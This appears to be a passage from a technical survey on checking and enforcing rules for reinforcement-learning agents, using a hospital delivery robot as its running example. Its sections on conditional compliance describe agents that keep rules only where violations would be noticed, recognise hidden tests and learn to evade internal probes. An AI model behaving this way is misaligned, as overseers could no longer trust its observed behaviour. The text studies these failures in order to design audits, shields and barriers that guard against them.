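The calculation assumes that the trips are independent. A robot that always takes the same action in the same state repeats itself, so 3,000 trips on 30 floor plans may amount to only 30 tests. Thirty clean tests give an upper limit of about 9.5%.

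The limit also applies only to trips drawn the same way as the test trips. Suppose the robot enters the closed area on every urgent delivery and on no other trip. If one test trip in 10,000 is urgent, 3,000 trips have a 74% chance of including no urgent ones. In a hospital where 5% of deliveries are urgent, the same robot enters the closed area on 5% of its trips. Engineers can test urgent deliveries separately, but only if they suspect that urgency matters. They can also train an adversary to search for violations, as researchers did with Go programs. A search can find failures that random trips would miss, but an unsuccessful search doesn't give an upper limit on the violation rate.

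### Different penalties, same behaviour

Suppose the robot never enters the closed area in any test. The engineer still doesn't know how large a gain would make it enter. Take two robots that can choose between the short, edge and long routes, one trained with a penalty of 31 and the other with a penalty of 3,000. If both learn the best policy, they take the long route on every trip at a step cost of 1. The short route is never the best choice here, so the table leaves it out:

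| Penalty | Step cost | Return on edge route | Return on long route | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | long |
| 3,000 | 1 | −295 | 2 | long |
| 31 | 5 | −18.1 | −30 | edge |
| 3,000 | 5 | −315 | −30 | long |

For a robot to follow the rule, the penalty has to exceed 30 times the step cost, which is 150 at a step cost of 5. Only the second robot still follows the rule at that step cost, and no number of trips at a step cost of 1 would have revealed this difference.

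Tests at higher step costs narrow the range of possible penalties. If a robot can read the step cost from a label and always picks the best route, compliance at a step cost of 50 means its penalty is at least 1,500. But if engineers have removed the forbidden moves, the robot complies at every step cost. A finite series of tests can therefore put a lower limit on the penalty, but it can't distinguish a very high penalty from a rule that no gain can outweigh.

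### Why one policy doesn't determine a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms search for a reward function that would explain the choices of an observed agent, usually called the expert. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. The reward usually isn't identifiable from one policy, as the penalties of 31 and 3,000 illustrate.

An engineer can learn more from a robot that chooses partly at random, because the frequency of its mistakes shows how much it prefers one route to another. With the original two routes, a robot with a penalty of 10 and a randomness of $\alpha = 1$ takes the short one on about one trip in 400. But a penalty of 16 gives the same rate if $\alpha = 2$, so the engineer has to know $\alpha$ to find the penalty.

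Even with $\alpha$ known, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The short route crosses two closed squares. A penalty of 10 for entering the area and a penalty of 5 for each closed square both subtract 10 from the reward for this route, so they produce the same choices, and observing more trips would not distinguish them. The choices would differ if staff opened a side door that created a 5-step route across just one closed square. With $\alpha = 1$, the robot with the penalty per square would take the new route on about 12% of trips, while the robot with the penalty for entering would take it on about one trip in 1,100.

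This holds more generally. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that demonstrations in one fixed environment leave some parts of the reward undetermined, including potential-based shaping and any rewards in states the expert cannot reach. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve this. (The dynamics are the rules for where each action leads.)

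Villin and colleagues propose an algorithm for choosing the dynamics. It first collects demonstrations under each available set in turn, then repeatedly picks the set expected to add the most information about the reward. They prove that, across the available dynamics, the loss from using the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds. In their experiments, the algorithm learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

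An engineer could use the trained robot as the expert and test it on floor plans chosen this way. But the proof assumes that the expert behaves optimally for the same reward under every set of dynamics, apart from a known amount of randomness. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of this. A trained network may behave arbitrarily in a building it has never seen, in which case the engineer can infer little about any reward from its choices there.

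### Goals and flaws in planning

Suppose a robot enters a closed area on one trip in 400. It might be weighing a penalty for entering against other rewards and choosing slightly at random, or it might treat the area as strictly forbidden but sometimes fail to see the sign. Its record would look the same in both cases, but the first problem calls for a larger penalty and the second for a better camera.

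Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for people. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly still has to find a planner and reward function for which $p(R) = \pi$.

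Their first theorem states that every reward function belongs to some such pair. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. For a robot that always takes the long route, all these explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the route with the highest return | the task reward, with a large enough penalty for entering |
| Always outputs the long route | zero everywhere |
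| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else |
| Finds the route with the lowest return | the first reward with every sign reversed |

In the last explanation, the robot gets a bonus for entering the closed area but stays out because its planner chooses the actions that earn the least reward. Watching it on more tasks doesn't necessarily rule this out, since the same planner can explain its behaviour there too.

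Mindermann and Armstrong show that simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, doesn't justify choosing the first explanation over the other three, although most people would reject those as contrived. Anyone who has a program for the first explanation can compute the policy from it and then build the second or third with a few extra lines, so those two are among the simplest available. Reversing every sign also takes only a few lines, so the fourth explanation is about as simple as the first.

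Both results depend on a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the contrived ones, and they support this by pointing to the number and variety of human biases.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer needs assumptions that behaviour can't supply, such as which mistakes are plausible. Engineers can make these assumptions more safely about a robot than about a person, because they have the robot's training code. They know that training pushed the robot towards higher returns, so it is implausible that the robot has the opposite goal and always picks the worst action for it. But because they don't know how far training succeeded, they still have to decide whether a rare entry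 into an area the robot usually avoids reflects its goal or a mistake.

### Inferring the constraint

Engineers often know the task reward and want to learn only what the expert treats as forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this field as inferring implicit constraints from the demonstrations of experts who follow them. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) gave an early example in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, using demonstrations of Pac-Man to learn unstated rules. Their agent learned one policy from the demonstrations and another from the game's reward, and a third component chose between them at each step. An observer could see which policy was in control, but the rule itself was still inside a learned policy.

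Scobee and Sastry, in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), looked instead for the set of forbidden states and actions that makes the demonstrations most probable. If $C$ is that set, their model gives a trip $\tau$ the probability

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z_C}.$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the trip's return, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks trips with high returns. The factor $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trip avoids everything in $C$ and 0 otherwise. The normaliser $Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$ over all permitted trips, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Forbidding a high-return trip that the expert never made shrinks $Z_C$ and so makes the demonstrated trips more probable.

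Suppose a porter makes three deliveries, all by the long route. Without penalties, the short route returns 6 and the long one returns 2. With $\beta = 1$ and nothing forbidden, the chance of choosing the long route is $e^2/(e^6+e^2)$, or 1.8%, and the chance of choosing it three times is about 1 in 170,000. If the short route is forbidden, the porter is certain to take the long route all three times. The three trips are therefore strong evidence of a constraint, provided that the porter's preference for the short route is as strong as assumed.

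The demonstrations are much weaker evidence about where the constraint lies. The short route crosses three squares between the pharmacy and the ward, and forbidding any one of them blocks it, so the demonstrations are equally probable whichever of the three is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with nothing forbidden and adds whichever restriction raises the probability of the demonstrations most. Here, forbidding a second square would not raise that probability any further, even though the hospital has closed two.

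*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) therefore defines a set of feasible constraints instead of a single one. Demonstrations of other tasks can shrink this set, as in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. For example, if the porter sometimes crosses the first square to reach a cupboard, that square must be permitted.

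A porter who takes the long route might be barred from the short one, or he might like the view, so his route alone doesn't show whether he is following a constraint. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods in this field therefore usually assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour.

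### Experiments with learned constraints

Checking every state and action separately is impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles and speeds. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of forbidden items with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$. Its output is close to 1 for permitted actions and close to 0 for forbidden ones. The method repeats three steps:

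1. Train an agent to earn the known reward while avoiding what the network currently forbids.
2. Compare the agent's trajectories with the expert's.
3. Adjust the network to permit more of what the expert does and less of what the agent does.

To make the adjustment, the method multiplies the network's outputs along each trajectory $\tau$ and calculates $g(\tau)$, the gradient of the logarithm of that product with respect to the weights $\theta$. The third step then moves the weights in the direction

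$$\bar g_{\text{expert}} - \bar g_{\text{agent}},$$

which is the average of $g$ over the expert's trajectories minus its average over the agent's. If the agent behaves like the expert, the two averages cancel and the network stops changing. An extra term rewards outputs close to 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

The method needs the task reward and a simulator without the constraints, but not the transition probabilities. It also assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the expert never breaks the constraints, and that each constraint depends only on the current state and action. The state would therefore have to record past visits for the method to infer the earlier rule about the isolation ward and the kitchen.

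In the first experiment, the intended behaviour was to travel clockwise around a track and collect 3 points on each golden tile. An agent trained on the points alone stepped back and forth on one tile. The other two experiments used simulated walking robots, a two-legged HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant. Moving backwards was easier for both, so the researchers forbade them from going more than 3 units behind the origin. In all three experiments, agents using the learned constraints matched the expert. An adapted imitation method, which was also given the reward, did equally well.

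The two methods differed when the researchers reused the Ant's constraints for two other agents, a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. With constraints from Anwar and colleagues' method, both agents performed as well as an expert. With the imitation method's constraints, they committed no violations, which would be a perfect score if violations were the only measure. But they earned less than agents trained with no constraints at all, apparently because the constraints forbade too much.

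An engineer could apply this method to the trained hospital robot by treating it as the expert. This would produce a separate network that marks squares as permitted or forbidden, which is easier to compare with a floor plan than the robot's weights are. But the method assumes a strict rule, so it would mark the closed area as forbidden for both the robot with a penalty of 31 and the one with a penalty of 3,000. It would then wrongly predict the first robot's behaviour at a step cost of 5. And if every closed area in the demonstrations had a red floor, "avoid red" would explain the robot's behaviour as well as "avoid closed areas".

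### Rules and the robots that follow them

An inferred constraint can also depend on how the expert moves. Suppose the expert is a heavy robot that needs two squares to stop. If it is one square from the closed area and rolling towards it at full speed, it can't avoid entering, so a careful robot never gets into that position. Its demonstrations therefore contain neither entries into the closed area nor fast approaches to the edge, and an algorithm has no basis for treating the two differently.

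*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the ideal case, methods that infer a constraint from an expert's behaviour recover the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which the expert can't avoid a violation. This set is larger than the *failure set*, the states in which a violation has already happened. Part of the proof shows that forbidding the whole tube leaves the best policies unchanged, because an expert who avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube.

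Second, a network can be trained to separate the expert's states from those of an unconstrained learner. The best such network outputs the logarithm of the ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does. This output is infinite exactly where the expert never goes. If the expert at least occasionally visits every state outside the tube, the states marked as forbidden are those inside it.

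They tested this on a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle. One version could turn and change speed quickly, while the other had less than half as much control. For each version, they trained experts on about 200 start and goal combinations, inferred constraints from the demonstrations, and separately calculated the true tubes. The inferred constraints resembled the tubes, and the forbidden area was larger for the less agile car. They attributed the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations covered poorly.

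For an agile agent, the tube is almost the same as the failure set. Qadri and colleagues note that most earlier studies used agile systems, which gave the impression that these methods recover the rule itself. The difference matters when engineers reuse a constraint on another robot. A light robot that can stop at once would needlessly avoid fast approaches if it were given the heavy robot's constraint. Giving the light robot's constraint to the heavy robot does little harm, because a heavy robot trained to stay out of the closed squares can learn for itself when to brake.

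An auditor could similarly mistake the constraint inferred from the heavy robot for the hospital's rule. To avoid this, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under different dynamics and keeping only the states that every inferred constraint forbids, but they have not tested the idea. Like the approach of Villin and colleagues, it changes the dynamics to separate the expert's aim from the circumstances in which the expert acted.

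### Rules kept only where someone would notice

All these methods work only if the recorded behaviour is typical of the agent. Suppose the engineers count entries with a door sensor that works on only a quarter of trips, and the log is empty after 3,000 trips. If the sensor fails independently of the robot's choices, the true rate is below about 0.4%. But if the robot enters whenever the sensor is off, it crosses the closed area on 75% of trips and the log is still empty.

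Keeping a rule only where a violation would be noticed is *conditional compliance*. Baum and colleagues argue that training on scored behaviour can't distinguish it from full compliance. This is separate from their claim that a reward can set only a price on violations. They call an episode scored if its record affects training, an evaluation result or a decision about deployment. A violation is noticed if the scoring would register it. The table applies these terms to trips on which the long route is blocked, so the robot must either cross the closed area or refuse the delivery for a return of 0:

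| Type of trip | Robot that always complies | Conditional robot | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored, violation would be noticed | refuses, earns 0 | refuses, earns 0 | none |
| Scored, violation would be missed | refuses, earns 0 | crosses, earns 6 | favours the conditional robot |
| Not scored | refuses | crosses | none |

Their first conclusion here, C2, is that neither robot incurs a penalty for violations during training. The conditional robot complies whenever a violation would be penalised. A larger penalty doesn't help, because neither robot ever incurs it. C2 also includes the claim that one can't tell from any training record whether an agent complies where violations would go unnoticed.

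In CoinRun, researchers could tell whether an agent had learned "get the coin" or "go right" by moving the coin. Baum and colleagues argue that no equivalent test exists for unnoticed violations, because trainers would have to notice a violation to train on it.

The second conclusion, C3, is that training favours the conditional robot if some tasks can be completed only by breaking the rule unnoticed. The advantage grows with *goal pressure*, the paper's term for how strongly training rewards finishing the task. Suppose the long route is blocked and the sensor is off on 1% of training trips, and a delivery earns $D$. The conditional robot then earns $0.01 \times (D - 4)$ more per trip on average, which is 0.06 at $D = 10$ and 0.96 at $D = 100$.

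C4 applies this to agents in use. Their actions are mostly not scored, and they can often predict whether anyone would notice a violation. They can sometimes also influence whether anyone notices, by choosing which tools or channels to use. Training therefore makes the policy whose compliance doesn't extend to most of the agent's work more likely than the other policy.

### How far the argument reaches

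Baum and colleagues state that C3 gives a direction but not a size, and that they don't claim trained agents are necessarily conditional. The size matters because, at $D = 10$, training that stops within 0.06 of the best return could produce either robot. The algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some policies over others that fit the data about equally well, would determine which.

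The bias could favour either policy. A preference for simple policies favours full compliance, since a robot that always complies doesn't need to check the sensor. But if a network already detects whether the sensor is on, using that information may be easy to learn, which would favour the policy that depends on the sensor. Baum and colleagues' earlier paper, *Norms at a Price*, does not say which bias is stronger. Their later paper adds that the two policies no longer fit equally well under goal pressure. This is correct, but a strong enough bias could still outweigh a small difference in reward.

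C3 also requires that the agent can predict when a violation would be noticed. If none of the robot's inputs reveal whether the sensor is on, the robot can't make its behaviour depend on the sensor. The average penalty for entering is then a quarter of the full penalty, and a large enough penalty keeps the robot out on every trip. Engineers can check a small robot's inputs for such clues, but an agent that reads emails, files and web pages receives far too many inputs to check.

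The engineers could run a hidden test by switching off the sensor the robot detects and installing a concealed one. If the robot then enters the closed area, they have found a conditional policy. If it stays out, that is evidence against a conditional policy only to the extent that the robot couldn't recognise the test. Suppose the engineers start with a 50% probability that the robot is conditional, and believe that half of all conditional robots can always recognise such tests. If the other half would fail, one passed test lowers the probability to 33%, and a thousand more passed tests of the same kind leave it at 33%.

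Baum and colleagues add that if an agent is trained on hidden tests, they become ordinary scored episodes, and the agent can learn from them how to tell a test from real use. They cite studies in which language models could often recognise tests and some behaved differently when they did, although the effects varied between models and sometimes went in opposite directions.

A random audit avoids part of this problem. Suppose ceiling cameras record every trip, and at the end of the month staff review 3,000 trips chosen at random. The robot can't know in advance which trips they will pick. If the reviewed trips contain no entries and the cameras capture every entry, the entry rate for the whole month is below about 0.1%, whether or not the robot is conditional. Baum and colleagues accept that random audits make detection harder to predict, but point out that a large enough gain can still outweigh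 the expected penalty. The audit also covers only the robot's behaviour in a building with cameras, so staff can't use it to estimate what the robot would do if the hospital removed them.

Interpretability could in principle provide evidence that behavioural tests can't. If the small robot policy had a fourth weight for whether the sensor is on, an engineer could read it. A value of zero would mean the policy ignores this input, however it behaved in tests. Baum and colleagues claim only that no current method does this reliably for the agents they have in mind. Unlike C2, that claim could become false as tools improve.

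Probing a model's internals for conditional compliance raises two problems. If researchers validate a probe against observed behaviour, it can miss whatever that behaviour doesn't reveal. And if training penalises what the probe detects, the policy can learn to evade the probe. Researchers can avoid the first problem by deliberately training a model to comply conditionally and checking whether the probe detects it, but they then have to assume that a conditional policy that arose by itself looks similar internally to the one they built.

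## Proving that the rule holds, or enforcing it outside the policy

After three thousand test trips without a violation, the agent could still break the rule on the next one, and the tests cover only the kinds of trip that the engineers thought to include. A proof covers every situation in the model it uses. If the policy is too complicated for a proof, engineers can put a simpler component between the policy and the motors and prove something about that component instead.

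### What a proof needs

The engineers need a rule in formal notation, a model of what each move can lead to, and a policy small enough to analyse.

Researchers often write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as $G$ ("always") and $X$ ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. The hospital's rule becomes $G\,\neg\text{closed}$. The earlier rule about the isolation ward and the kitchen becomes

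$$G(\text{isolation} \rightarrow (\neg\text{kitchen}\; W\; \text{disinfected})),$$

where $W$ means "until, if that ever happens". Both are *safety specifications*, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain as statements that something bad should never happen. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The robot eventually delivers the medicine" is a different kind of statement, because a robot that has dawdled for an hour might still deliver.

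A model checker is a program that takes a rule, a model and a fixed policy. It starts from every permitted starting state and follows the policy through every outcome the model allows, until it finds no new states. If it never reaches a closed square, the rule holds in the model. Otherwise, it returns a path to a closed square, which engineers can use to work out what to fix.

A floor plan with 60 squares and 20 doors, each open or shut, has about 63 million states, which a computer can work through. With 30 doors, it has about 64 billion. Specialised methods handle many states at once, but the growth in the number of states remains a problem.

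The proof also depends on the model being accurate. Suppose the model leaves out the uneven floor, so that every move along the edge route succeeds in the model. A robot that always takes this route then passes the check, although the real robot slips into the closed area on 10% of trips.

Cameras make the model much harder to write, since the model would have to describe every image the robot might receive. Engineers therefore usually reason about a summary of the state, such as position and speed. The proof then holds only if the robot's vision system computes that summary correctly.

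### Bounding a network's outputs

An engineer can calculate the range of a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs, rather than running it on one input at a time. The small robot policy from earlier is simple enough for this calculation to be done by hand. Its score for the short route is $z = 4 - 2.4x_r - 0.8x_s$, where $x_r$ measures the red floor and $x_s$ the "closed" sign. This policy gives every route some probability, so nobody could prove that it never enters the closed area. Suppose the engineers change it to take the short route exactly when $z$ is above 0.

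They now ask whether the robot stays out whenever it sees the sign, whatever the colour of the floor. With $x_s = 1$ and $x_r$ anywhere from 0 to 3, $z$ lies between −4 and 3.2. The upper end is positive, so the rule fails at $x_r = 0$, which is the repainted grey floor. They can find this failure without first guessing that colour matters. The same calculation proves that the robot stays out whenever $x_r$ is above about 1.33.

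Larger networks are harder to verify because simple bounds become too loose. Suppose an input between 0 and 1 feeds two units that both output that same number, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. A method that tracks only each unit's range gives bounds of −1 and 1, because it ignores that the two outputs are always equal. An exact method can split the problem into cases according to which units are active, but 50 units that are each on or off give $2^{50}$ cases, about a million billion. Verification tools avoid checking most of these cases, though the number left varies a lot from one question to the next.

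In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tested how far the inputs to a policy for the video game Pong could move from a given state before the policy changed its action. The policy had only seven inputs, such as the ball's position and speed. When the policy was a neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The difficulty can therefore vary widely within a single network, although these times from 2018 don't show what current tools can do.

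### VIPER and the proof about a tree

Bastani and colleagues' main proposal was to replace the network with something easier to analyse. Their algorithm, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate the network. According to *MAVIPER* (2022), which adapts VIPER to several agents, the original can start from a policy trained by any single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm. VIPER repeats four steps:

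1. Let the current tree act and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network acts.
2. Look up the network's action in each of these states and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample from the data, favouring states where the wrong action would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, it keeps the tree that performs best on held-out data. Because the tree chooses the actions in step 1, the data include states that it reaches only through its own mistakes.

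The weight in step 3 is $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, the network's expected return minus the return from the worst available action. In the example of the robot with two routes and a penalty of 10, the long route is worth 2 at the pharmacy and the short route −4, so the weight is 6. One square along the long route, going on is worth 3 and turning back is worth 1, so the weight is 2. VIPER is therefore three times as likely to draw a given record from the pharmacy, where a mistake means entering the closed area, as one from that square. On Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a version without the weights needed 7,967. Checking a state took under 3 seconds with the smaller tree.

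The clearest proof concerned a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom of the screen and misses the paddle. A network had played perfectly in 50 test games, and so did a tree with 31 nodes. The researchers then tried to prove that the tree never loses. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because repeating the argument covers games of any length.

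Both the tree and the game follow linear formulas within each region of the state space, so this claim becomes a long combination of linear inequalities. The researchers gave its negation to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying such a combination. The claim is true if no such values exist, but Z3 found some in which the ball started near the side of the screen and the paddle swung back and forth and missed it. After the researchers either added one node to the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer, Z3 found no further failures. Each check took under 5 seconds.

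Bastani and colleagues note that the original network did not fail in this case, but that they had no way of knowing whether it failed in others. Their proof covers only the repaired tree. Likewise, the hospital would have to deploy the tree it verified, because the proof would guarantee nothing about a robot running the network that the tree came from.

The other results show how much a proof depends on the property the engineers choose to check. A three-node tree balanced a pole on a cart, and Z3 proved that the pole stays up, but only for ten steps and under simplified physics. The researchers also tried to prove that a similar controller makes the pole settle upright. Neither the tree nor the network had this property, although both had perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. In a harder task with a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and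 earned about 96% of the network's reward, but the paper reports no proof about that tree.

### Shields

A shield needs a formal rule and a model, but it doesn't need a policy small enough to analyse. Alshiekh and colleagues build one in five steps, which for the hospital robot are:

1. Write the rule as an automaton, a diagram of states in which one state means "violated". For the closed area, the automaton moves to that state as soon as the robot enters.
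2. Write a simplified model of the building that lists every outcome each move might have. It can list too many outcomes but must not leave out any that could happen.
3. Combine the two into a game. The environment picks what happens next, the robot picks a move, and the robot loses if it ever reaches the "violated" state.
4. Find all the states from which the robot can avoid losing for ever, whatever the environment does.
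5. In each of those states, permit only the moves that are certain to lead to another of them.

This is an instance of reactive synthesis. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the method divides a specification's variables into those the environment controls and those the system controls, then automatically constructs a system that satisfies the specification.

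Step 4 matters because a shield that looks only one move ahead can permit a move that makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a heavy robot has a top speed of 3. On each move, it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it advances a number of squares equal to its new speed. It is travelling at speed 2 towards the closed area, with five free squares ahead.

A one-step shield checks only whether the next move ends in the closed area. It lets the robot accelerate to speed 3, which leaves two free squares ahead. The robot then brakes to 2 and crosses both. At the next step it can slow down only to 1, so every available move ends in the closed area and the shield has none it can permit.

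The full method works backwards. It first discards the states in which every move enters the closed area at once: speed 2 with no free squares, and speed 3 with fewer than two. It then discards speed 3 with exactly two free squares, because the best move from there leads to speed 2 with none. Another pass finds nothing more to discard. The robot therefore needs the following room:

| Speed | Free squares needed |
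|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |

With five free squares, the full shield forbids speeding up, since that would leave two squares and the robot needs three. It permits staying at speed 2, which leaves three squares when the robot needs only one. Qadri and colleagues call the states the shield discarded the backward reachable tube.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield blocks any attempt to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit not written into the rule, because 6 more litres could arrive before the valve can close.

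The guarantee fails if something happens that the model excludes. If the floor is wet and the robot slows down half as quickly, the table above is wrong. A more pessimistic model would cover wet floors, but it would also make the robot drive more slowly on dry ones.

The shield described here ignores how likely each outcome is, so it forbids the edge route because of the 10% chance of slipping. *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2021) reports three difficulties that Jansen and co-authors identified in 2020: checking the model takes a lot of computation, shields can obstruct useful exploration, and safety in a random environment requires a risk threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, as with a cost budget. If the hospital permits any move with a risk of at most 1%, ten such moves can add up to a risk of almost 10%.

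### What the policy learns behind a shield

Engineers can place the shield before the policy, so that the robot chooses from a list of permitted moves, or after it, so that the shield replaces a forbidden choice. The second arrangement also works on a robot that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

If the robot is still training, the engineers have to decide what it learns from a replaced move. Suppose it tries the short route and the shield sends it along the long route instead, for a return of 2. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. One is to credit that return to the attempted move. Both routes then have a value of 2 at the pharmacy, and a robot that breaks ties by taking the first move in its list might attempt the short route on every trip. The other is to punish the attempt so that the robot learns to avoid it, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that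 the final policy may still contain forbidden moves.

They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. The same applies when the robot chooses from a list of permitted moves, as in the earlier example of training with a mask. The hospital therefore can't use a year of trips without a violation while the shield is on as evidence that the robot would keep the rule without it.

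### Deriving permitted actions from written norms

Temporal logic suits rules such as "never enter these squares". Neufeld argues that it is less suitable for legal and ethical norms, which have exceptions and depend on definitions, and that people can easily make mistakes translating such norms into it by hand. In Neufeld's example, drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. To work out that these two norms conflict, a program needs a further norm that turning right counts as proceeding.

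The normative supervisor, which Neufeld and co-authors introduced in 2021, stores norms in defeasible deontic logic. In this notation, a conclusion about what is obligatory or forbidden can give way to an exception. A hospital might write:

- Entering the closed area is forbidden.
- Crossing the yellow tape counts as entering the closed area.
- Entering is permitted while a patient alarm is sounding inside.

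At each step, the supervisor translates the robot's surroundings into a list of facts and passes the facts and the norms to a theorem prover. If the robot is at the tape and no alarm is sounding, the prover derives that crossing is forbidden, and the supervisor removes that move. If an alarm is sounding, the exception overrides the prohibition and the move stays available. Staff can read the norms and change them without retraining the robot.

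Sometimes every move breaks a norm, for example if staff close a corridor while the robot is in it. The supervisor then scores each move by how much of the norm system it violates and recommends the one with the lowest score. In the Pac-Man tests described earlier, filtering moves this way almost eliminated violations.

The supervisor needs only a way to label the current state with facts, not a model of where moves lead, so it is easier to build than a shield. But without such a model, it can't detect that the heavy robot is about to run out of braking distance unless somebody writes a norm about approach speeds.

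Later projects try to learn some of the reasoning as well. Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), describes an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge or have fallen into the water. The agent stores default rules that link such facts to obligations, such as "someone is in the water, so rescue them", and an order of priority for when it can't meet every obligation. It starts without some of these rules and learns them from a "moral judge", which could be a group of stakeholders. When the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the rule.

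In Dargasz's design, a shield enforces prohibitions, such as not pushing someone off the bridge. Blocking moves can't fulfil a duty to rescue someone from the water, so a separately trained network carries out rescues. The rules and priorities are explicit, but the skill of rescuing remains in learned parameters. In a simulated bridge world, the prototype learned to derive its obligations and act on them. Dargasz notes that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, among other weaknesses. A rule that puts rescue first therefore applies even when the rescue is almost certain to fail.

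*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents π-NoCCHIO, in which several advisers represent different stakeholders and each supplies arguments about whether a norm applies. One argument can defeat a norm, and another can defeat that argument and restore the norm. In the hospital, an emergency might suspend the ban on the closed corridor, and an infection risk might reinstate it. A symbolic reasoning engine works out the result, and the agent is trained with reinforcement learning to act on it.

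An auditor could read why a norm applied in a particular case, but the agent's compliance still depends on what it learned. Alcaraz lists formal guarantees as future work and warns that an agent may learn to game the norms, as agents sometimes game rewards. Norms also have to be in a structured form, which people often have to write by hand. To reduce this work, the thesis includes an algorithm that extracts from data the arguments behind the advisers' decisions.

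### The case for removing the option

A robot with a high penalty and a robot with a working shield both stay out of the closed area on ordinary trips. Baum and colleagues argue that for some norms, only the shield is acceptable. They call these norms the prohibitive core, and their premise P6 is that no gain to the agent's task should justify breaking them, whether or not anyone would notice. The core includes keeping confidences, staying within granted permissions, leaving oversight mechanisms alone, and getting approval before irreversible actions such as deleting data. Speed limits are outside the core, because people accept that a driver may take a little more risk to save a little time.

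Conclusion C5 is that a penalty is the wrong way to represent a core norm, because a large enough gain can outweigh it. Conclusion C6 concerns the evidence needed to rely on a policy, which would have to show what the policy does where nobody would notice a violation. Baum and colleagues' premise P7 is that nothing currently provides this evidence. They conclude that compliance with core norms must not depend on what the policy chooses, so designers have to remove the forbidden actions from its options.

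C5 has the same limits as the earlier argument about prices, so it matters little for a robot on a fixed floor plan with known rewards. C6 has a stronger practical basis, because a barrier is much easier to test than a policy. The conditional robot behaved differently when the door sensor was off, but a list of closed squares works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so testing it gives evidence of how it will work at night. With 60 squares and four moves from each, a program can check all 240 combinations.

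Baum and colleagues argue that the barrier would still be preferable even if better tools could one day verify that a policy has good dispositions. An agent that relies on its own disposition decides for itself when an exception is justified, mostly without supervision, and they think people should keep this decision. In their example, an email agent handles ordinary correspondence, but any message to a recipient outside an authorised list goes through a gate, where a person approves exceptions. This preference for a barrier depends on a view about who should have authority over machines, so a reader who accepts the rest of the argument could still reject it.

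### What a barrier has to recognise

A barrier can block only what it can detect. Detection is easy when the software controls the forbidden action, as with file permissions, because an agent without access to a file can't read it. For the hospital robot, the shield needs data on which square the robot is on, and a learned vision system may supply it. Enforcing a confidentiality norm requires judging whether a permitted message paraphrases a secret. Baum and colleagues concede that learned components can only approximate this, and that nobody has yet met the requirement in C6 in such cases.

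They argue that the remaining problem is still easier. Engineers can test a recogniser directly and make it pass doubtful cases to a person. But if the barrier is present during training, the reward can favour any forbidden action that a recognition error lets through, so the errors may not stay random.

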